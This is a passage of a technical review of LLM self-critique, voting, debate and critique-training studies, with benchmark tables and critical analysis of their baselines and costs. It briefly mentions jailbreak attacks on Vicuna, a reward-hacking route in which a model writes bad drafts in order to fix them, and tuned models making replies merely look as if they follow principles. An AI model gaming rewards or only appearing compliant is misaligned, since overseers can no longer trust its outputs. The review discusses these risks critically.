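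In the main comparisons, the actor and supervisor were the same version of GPT-5.4, with the actor set to low reasoning effort and the supervisor to high. The table gives accuracy in percent. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Test | Actor alone | Vote over five samples | Reflexion | Critique, one round | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
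| GPQA Diamond | 92.8 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | not reported | 41.7 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 50.0 |

Chen reports that step-by-step critique beats the vote by 5.0 points on GPQA and 8.3 on LiveCodeBench. Both figures use the number of rounds that scored best on the test itself, which can't be known in advance for new questions. After one round, the procedure did worse than the vote on all three tests. After every later round, it beat the vote on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, so choosing the best round exaggerates the lead on those two tests but doesn't fully explain it.

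The baselines are harder to accept. On GPQA, a vote over five samples scored almost three points lower than a single answer from the same model, which is unusual. Four rounds of critique beat the single answer by 2.1 points, or four questions out of 198, in one run. On AIME, the actor supposedly scored 26.7 percent alone and 88.9 percent with a vote over five attempts. A vote can produce a jump like that only if the wrong answers rarely match. Also, 88.9 percent is not a possible score for one run over 30 problems, since 26 right answers make 86.7 percent and 27 make 90.0. The figures for the actor, the vote and the critique may well come from different set-ups.

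Chen argues that critique helps most when the supervisor is much better than the actor, and reports a correlation of 0.90 between the size of that gap and the gain. Yet the largest gain, from 26.7 to 90.0 percent on AIME, came when the supervisor and actor had the same score.

The other pairs of models show that critique can also lower accuracy. Nemotron-3-Super scored 79.2 percent on GPQA alone and at best 61.1 with criticism from GLM-5.1, a model that scored 86.2. On AIME it scored 90.2 percent alone and at best 80.0 with criticism. Using a better critic did not prevent these losses. The break-even formula implies that a strong model can easily lose accuracy this way, although 18 points on GPQA is so large a drop that problems with answer format or length may have contributed. On programming problems, all the pairs of open models did worse with critique than the actor did alone. Chen argues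 that this is because the decisive evidence of a bug is in what the program does when it runs, which a critic that only reads the code can't see.

### Rewriting eight solutions before the vote

*Refining Over Resampling* combines self-critique with voting. In the main experiments, the model refined each of eight solutions four times before the vote. If a few corrections turn right answers into wrong ones, the other solutions can outvote them.

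The most useful result comes from a version in which the model still continues and corrects its solutions but gets no written critique. The table gives accuracy in percent for two Qwen models on AMC, a set of competition problems, and OlympiadBench, which is harder.

| Model and test | Vote over eight | Rewriting without critique | Rewriting with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
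| 1.5B, AMC | 17.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| 1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| 7B (mathematics), MATH-500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| 7B (mathematics), AMC | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| 7B (mathematics), OlympiadBench | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

Critique helped in all six of these cases, and in three of four others on small sets of AIME problems, with one tie. This consistency is some evidence that critique helps, but the effect is small. The 1.5B model gained 28.6 points on MATH-500, and 26.2 of those came from rewriting alone. Removing the critique also removes the tokens spent on writing and reading it, so the comparison can't show what the researchers conclude, that critique does more than increase the token budget.

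The 1.5B model's low starting score also makes its improvement hard to interpret. In Mirzaei's experiments, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 58.0 percent on 150 of the MATH-500 problems with only a vote over eight samples, the same score the model here reached after rewriting. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, one with more training in following instructions. If the first solutions here often lacked a readable final answer, several rounds of rewriting would have fixed that without correcting any mathematical mistakes.

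With refinement, each solution takes 13 calls instead of one. Compared with the vote, the 1.5B model used about 728 trillion extra operations per problem, for an average gain of 12.5 points across five tests. The 7B model used about 2,624 trillion extra operations per problem, for an average gain of 5.6 points. If a vote over eight solutions takes eight times as much compute as one greedy solution, these figures imply that refinement used roughly 34 times as much compute as the vote for the small model and 6 times as much for the large one. With that much compute, the vote could have used hundreds of samples for the small model and dozens for the large one.

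Individual corrections were unreliable. For some models and rounds, they spoiled more solutions than they fixed, and only the vote kept this from lowering the final score. In an example that the paper presents as a critique leading to a valid derivation, the critique's equation and the new derivation were both wrong. The problem asks for an angle in a triangle with two equal sides, and the first-round solution already had the correct answer, 28 degrees. In the second round, the critique claimed there was a mistake and proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The new solution did not use this equation. This time it treated the wrong pair of angles as equal, and it again arrived at 28 degrees.

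### Learning from scored attempts

*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why a criticism in the prompt can improve the next answer. It treats a critique loop as a form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Ordinary examples pair a question with a good answer, whereas the prompt in a critique loop contains a question and several attempts, each followed by a score. The attempts may all be bad, so the model has to learn by comparing them.

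To make this tractable, the researchers replace language with a simple numerical task, where an answer is a list of numbers and a better answer is closer to the true one. Take the case of two attempts. Let y₁ be the attempt with the higher score, y₂ the other, and ŷ the model's current guess. One step of learning from the comparison gives

new guess = ŷ + 2ηβ × (y₁ − y₂),

where η sets the size of the step and β, between 0 and 1, is larger when the current guess is closer to the worse attempt. The guess moves in the direction that leads from the worse attempt to the better one.

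Suppose the true answer is 5, the current guess is 4, and the two attempts are 5 and 3. The guess is equally far from both, so β is 0.5. With η also at 0.5, the new guess is 4 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 5. If the critic scores the attempts the wrong way round, the new guess is 4 + 0.5 × (3 − 5) = 3. A wrong ranking moves the guess as far from the truth as a correct one moves it closer, so if the critic ranks the attempts correctly with probability q, the average movement towards the truth is 2q − 1 times the full step. At q = 0.5 the model gains nothing on average, however many rounds it runs.

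Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can carry out this calculation as it reads the prompt. One layer of the right design is enough for two attempts, and their construction needs N − 1 blocks of layers to rank N attempts. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training gives a real language model those weights or that a written critique works like a numerical score. In their experiments, a small transformer that they trained on the numerical task learned to improve its guesses from scored attempts, and it got much worse as they replaced more of the scores with random numbers.

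Their tests on language models are consistent with this, though they can't confirm the mechanism. On BBQ's questions about stereotypes, Vicuna-7B improved most on the kinds of bias where it was best at checking its own answers. The more errors the researchers added to perfectly accurate critiques, the worse its final answers became. It benefited from up to three rounds of accurate critiques, but got worse after about one round of its own. Accurate critiques were not sufficient, since a model with 1.8 billion weights failed to correct itself even when its critiques were almost always right.

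This helps to explain why self-critique has a better record on harm than on mathematics. A model that can't find the faulty step in a proof may easily recognise that a text explains how to build a weapon. Wang and colleagues attacked Vicuna with the kind of optimised text used against RAIN, and found that the model judged its own replies correctly almost every time. One check followed by a new reply cut the attack's success rate from 95 to 1 percent, while a prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly cut it only to 94. Against another attack, which disguises the request in fluent prose, the check cut the rate from 91 to 29 percent. On Llama-2, which had more safety training, the reminder alone stopped every attack, so the check could not lower the success rate further.

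All the requests in this test were harmful, so refusing was always the right response. In ordinary use most requests are harmless, and a check can spoil a good answer by refusing a reasonable question. If 99 of 100 requests already get a good reply, a check that ruins 2 percent of the good replies will spoil about two and fix at most one. A company might accept that if one harmful reply is much worse than one needless refusal, but then it has to weight the two errors differently, which a plain accuracy score does not do.

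## Untrained procedures against models trained to critique

How often critiques fix wrong answers or spoil right ones depends partly on the critic, and developers can train a critic to do better. Studies of this training usually compare the trained critic with an untrained version of the procedure. The gap between the two shows what prompting alone fails to achieve, if both versions start from the same model, have equally good prompts and use similar compute per request.

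### A separate model that corrects

Aligner, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a separate model trained on pairs of original and corrected answers. It reads a question and another model's answer and writes a better version without a critique step, so one Aligner can correct the output of many models, including those whose weights a user can't change.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used Aligner as a baseline. A judge model preferred Aligner's version to the original answer only 46.9 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 72.6 percent when the models rewrote their own answers without any critique. This is weak evidence against trained correctors in general, because Yu and colleagues used a ready-made Aligner and did not train one on their own tasks.

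### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

Yu and colleagues' own method, RCO, trains a critic and leaves the model that writes the answers, the actor, unchanged:

1. The actor answers a question.
2. The critic writes four critiques of the answer.
3. The actor writes five new answers in response to each critique.
4. A judge model compares each new answer with the original, once in each order.
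5. The average of these ten verdicts is the critique's reward, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

A critique that leads to six wins, two ties and two losses gets a reward of 0.7. If p(c) is the original probability of critique c and U(c) its reward, the training aims for a critic with the probabilities

p*(c) ∝ p(c) × exp(U(c) / β),

where a smaller β makes the critic favour high rewards more strongly. Suppose two critiques are equally likely and have rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. With β at 0.3, the first becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the second.

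The researchers trained five critics on answers from four Llama models, covering dialogue, summaries, general questions, mathematics and programming. The judge made 320,000 comparisons to produce each critic's training data. The table shows the percentage of questions from other datasets on which GPT-4 preferred the new answer to the original, counting ties as half. The middle column gives results for critics trained on a judge's opinion of the critiques themselves.

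| Critic | Untrained | Trained on which critique looks better | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Three of the five untrained critics scored below the 72.6 percent that the actors reached by rewriting without a critique, so untrained critiques were often worse than none, even though they took an extra model call. RCO's 6 to 12 point advantage over rewriting alone is the better measure of what a good critique adds.

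The pattern is similar for answers that a program can check. Averaged over five actors, first answers on GSM8K were right 42.1 percent of the time and rewritten ones 54.4 percent. With LLaMA-2-7B as the critic, rewritten answers were right 48.9 percent of the time before the critic was trained and 64.3 percent after. With LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy rose from 58.1 to 71.0 percent, but some of the actors were weaker LLaMA-2 models, which a stronger critic can help by revealing the solution. Yu and colleagues did not compare these results with a vote over several answers, which is hard to beat in mathematics.

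The trained and untrained critics use the same base model and make the same number of calls. It is unclear how much a better prompt could have narrowed the gap between them. Human annotators often preferred the trained critiques for their clear suggestions and detailed steps, which a prompt can also ask for.

The annotators also found that a better-looking critique need not lead to a better answer. They compared RCO with the version trained on the appearance of critiques, using LLaMA-3-8B for both. They preferred RCO's critique in 38.0 percent of cases and the other critic's in 29.5 percent. RCO's lead was larger for the resulting answers, at 47.5 percent to 27.0 percent. The other critic's analysis was often more thorough, but its suggestions were vaguer and it sometimes criticised the wrong thing.

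LLaMA-3-8B did about as well when it judged the revisions for its own training as when stronger models judged them. The critic can therefore learn from the effects of its critiques without a better model to imitate.

### Practice in reading other solutions

Training a model to solve problems alone gives it no practice in comparing its solution with someone else's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, added this practice to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems:

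1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The program picks two of them, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. The model reads both solutions and answers again, four or eight times depending on the model.
4. Training rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, for both the first solutions and the later answers.

The baseline was the same model trained with the same algorithm on the same problems, but without the paired solutions. This is a stronger control than an untrained model because it separates the effect of practicing debate from the effect of practicing mathematics. The comparison is not perfectly even, since the new method also gives the model up to twice as many answers per problem to learn from.

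The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four mathematics tests. Each cell shows the accuracy of a vote over five agents' first answers, then of a vote after the agents have read one another's answers once. The debate-trained models learned from pairs with the two most common answers.

| Model | Ordinary training | Debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 33.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
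| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 → 53.6 | 56.7 → 61.6 |

Debating lowered the largest model's score by 0.6 points with ordinary training, but raised it by 4.9 points with debate training. The debate-trained version already led by 2.5 points in the vote on first answers, and its lead grew to 8.0 points after the debate.

The averages give equal weight to MATH-500, with 500 problems, and to three competition tests with about 100 problems between them. On MATH-500, debate changed the trained models' scores by only 0.3, −1.1 and 0.2 points. Nearly all the benefit of debate therefore comes from the small tests, although averaging over five runs makes those results somewhat steadier.

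The debate also used ten answers, while the vote used only five. Liu and colleagues don't report a vote with ten answers, but they report larger votes on the competition tests. The table compares these for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Answers used | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, vote | 32 | 86.8 | 33.0 | 26.6 |
| Debate training, debate | 10 | 88.0 | 37.9 | 32.2 |
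| Debate training, vote | 32 | 93.6 | 43.4 | 34.4 |

The debate-trained model did better with ten answers than the ordinary model did with 32, so the training helped. But the trained model may not need to debate. On MATH-500, a vote over only four of its answers scored 88.4 percent, while its debate scored 88.2 percent.

Liu and colleagues also extend the martingale argument, in which agents that only count answers do not become more accurate on average. In their version, each agent also examines the solutions and adds a total weight of m to the possible answers. If b is the average part of this weight that goes to the correct answer, the expected belief becomes

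E[p′] = p + (b − m × p) / (S + N + m),

where p is the old belief, S the agent's total weight before the exchange and N the number of answers it reads. Take an agent with S = 5 and p = 0.6 that reads three answers and adds a weight of 2. If 1.6 of that goes to the correct answer, its expected belief rises to 0.6 + (1.6 − 1.2)/10 = 0.64. If only 0.8 does, its belief falls to 0.56.

An agent's own examination therefore helps only when it favours the correct answer more strongly than the agent already did. The benefit shrinks each round because S keeps growing, and the agents' answers also become more alike, which makes a vote less useful. In the experiments, accuracy on the competition tests rose in the early rounds and then fell. The theorem only assumes that training improves the examination.

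### Fine-tuning on the revised replies

A company that runs critique and revision can use the drafts and improved replies as training data. *Reflect* tested this with GPT-4.1-Mini, the constitution of 12 unusual principles and a sample of 2,000 real chatbot requests. One version of the model learned to imitate 1,664 revised replies. Another learned from 1,364 pairs of draft and revision through preference tuning, which makes the better reply in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

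The judge then scored replies written without any principles in the prompt. The original model averaged 1.68 out of 5, the imitation-trained one 4.60 and the preference-tuned one 1.70.

The original model scored only 1.68 because it had no instruction to be poetic or to think seven generations ahead. With the constitution in its prompt, it scored 4.55, and with the full Reflect procedure, 4.65. Fine-tuning therefore did about as well as putting the principles in the prompt. It saves the tokens of a long prompt, but the rise from 1.68 greatly overstates what it achieved. The judge also probably favors replies that mention each principle, which could have raised the score.

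Preference tuning may have failed because of how the pairs were made. The model had written the drafts with the constitution in its prompt, so most of them already had the humour, the poetry and the historical parallel. Preference tuning learns from the difference between two replies, so it gets little information about features they share. Pairing each revision with a reply written without the principles would have been a better test. The preference tuning also used a much lower learning-rate setting and fewer passes through the data.

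Training a model to write replies without also training it to critique them can make critique harder. Running Reflect on the fine-tuned models, for example, could give worse results than running it on an ordinary model. The researchers suspect that the tuned models had learned to make replies look as if they followed the principles, for instance by naming them, so the self-rating step missed the remaining faults. Even when that step found a fault, a nearly correct reply may have been harder to criticise.

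### Training the critique itself

*Reflect* suggested that future work train models to critique better, and the same team took this up in Reflect-Reasoning. Bell and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to write a draft, check it against whatever principles the prompt contains, decide whether to revise, and write a critique and a new reply, all in a single call.

In the first phase of training, each model imitated examples in which it had written the draft and GPT-4.1 had written the rest. Every example used 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, so that the model could not memorise one list. The second phase was reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge model that required the revision to be better than the draft and the draft to be at least as good as one from the original model. Without the second condition, a model could earn rewards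 by writing bad drafts and then fixing them.

The baseline was the original version of each model, prompted to follow the same steps in separate calls. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the final replies on 16 principles that were not in the training pool. The table gives the trained model's win rate in percent, counting each tie as half a win. The third column includes only requests where both versions revised their drafts.

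| Model | All requests | Both revised | Untrained version revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5 | 58.6 | not reported |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2 | 64.6 | 21.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0 | 76.9 | 98.7 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9 | 82.9 | 62.8 |

The last column covers all the evaluation sets, on which the trained versions revised 91 to 100 percent of their drafts. For Qwen and the larger Olmo, much of the trained version's advantage disappears when both versions revise. For both Olmo models, the remaining advantage could be due to chance. Telling the untrained versions to revise every draft might therefore have closed part of the gap. Mistral's result is the clearest evidence that training improved critique, because its untrained version revised almost every draft and still did worse than the trained one.

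Length is another possible explanation. On average, the trained models' final replies were about twice as long as the untrained procedure's. When their replies were no longer than the untrained procedure's, Mistral still won 73.1 percent of comparisons and Tulu 75.8 percent, but Olmo-3-7B won only 45.2 percent. The two largest models wrote too few replies that short for this check.

The judge is also less reliable here than its overall agreement with people suggests. On the new principles, it agreed with the human majority in 96.6 percent of cases when the trained model was compared with a plain system prompt, but in only 60.7 percent when it was compared with untrained critique. In finance, a subject the training had not covered, agreement on comparisons with untrained critique was 46.7 percent, though there were only 15 of them. People also preferred the trained model to untrained critique,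 but by a much smaller margin than the judge did. Their individual votes gave it a win rate of 69.9 percent on the new principles and 56.9 percent in finance, while the judge gave it 83.7 and 85.0 percent on the same comparisons.

Bell and colleagues left a third subject, law, out of their main results because they doubted the judge there. In the judge's comparisons with untrained critique, the trained Qwen model won only 12.0 percent on a list of 12 legal principles, but 47.3 percent on the full list of 53. A difference that large is a good reason for doubt. But on comparisons with untrained critique, the judge's choices matched people's slightly more often in law, at 60.0 percent, than in finance, which stayed in the main results.

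The baseline had the same underlying model but no help from GPT-4.1, so some of the gap may come from copying a stronger critic. In a test of this with Tulu, the model beat its untrained version in 64.4 percent of comparisons after the imitation phase alone. Reinforcement learning raised this to 79.7 percent with the original Tulu as judge, and to 86.9 percent with a stronger judge. A model can therefore improve its critiques using its own judgements as the reward, at least after learning the format from GPT-4.1.

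### Paying once or on every request

Training takes more compute at the start, but it can reduce the compute needed for each later request. Collecting training data from 2,000 requests to Reflect would take about 7.4 million tokens, at the 3,717 tokens per request used in its tests. The fine-tuned model then saves at least 2,975 tokens per request compared with Reflect, because it needs neither the critique nor the constitution. These savings would offset the tokens used to collect the data after roughly 2,500 requests, and the compute used for fine-tuning somewhat later.

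That calculation holds for only one constitution, because a new principle requires collecting new revisions and training again. Training on fixed principles also may not carry over well to new ones. Bell and colleagues trained a version of Olmo-3-7B with Constitutional AI and put the new principles in its prompt. Reflect-Reasoning still won 77.1 percent of comparisons against it, though only 59.0 percent in finance.

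Reflect-Reasoning avoids retraining for each new list, but whether it saves money per request depends on token prices. It used an average of 2,148 tokens per request, of which it wrote 1,424, while the untrained procedure used 3,487 and wrote 805. Providers usually charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads. From these averages, Reflect-Reasoning is cheaper only if a written token costs less than about 3.2 times as much as a read one. At five times the price, the untrained procedure costs about 15 percent less.

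An RCO critic doesn't save compute in this way, because it still has to write a critique and the actor still has to rewrite its answer. The benefit of training has to come from better answers, though training may also allow a smaller critic. The trained LLaMA-3-8B critic led to slightly better revisions than an untrained critic with 70 billion weights, scoring 84.3 percent against 82.2 percent in GPT-4's comparisons, although the larger critic did better on GSM8K.

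Training also gives a company less control. Reflect-Reasoning has no revision threshold to set and no explicit way to prioritize one principle over another. A company that can't train the model it uses could still train a separate critic, because RCO changes only the critic's weights and uses just the actor's answers.
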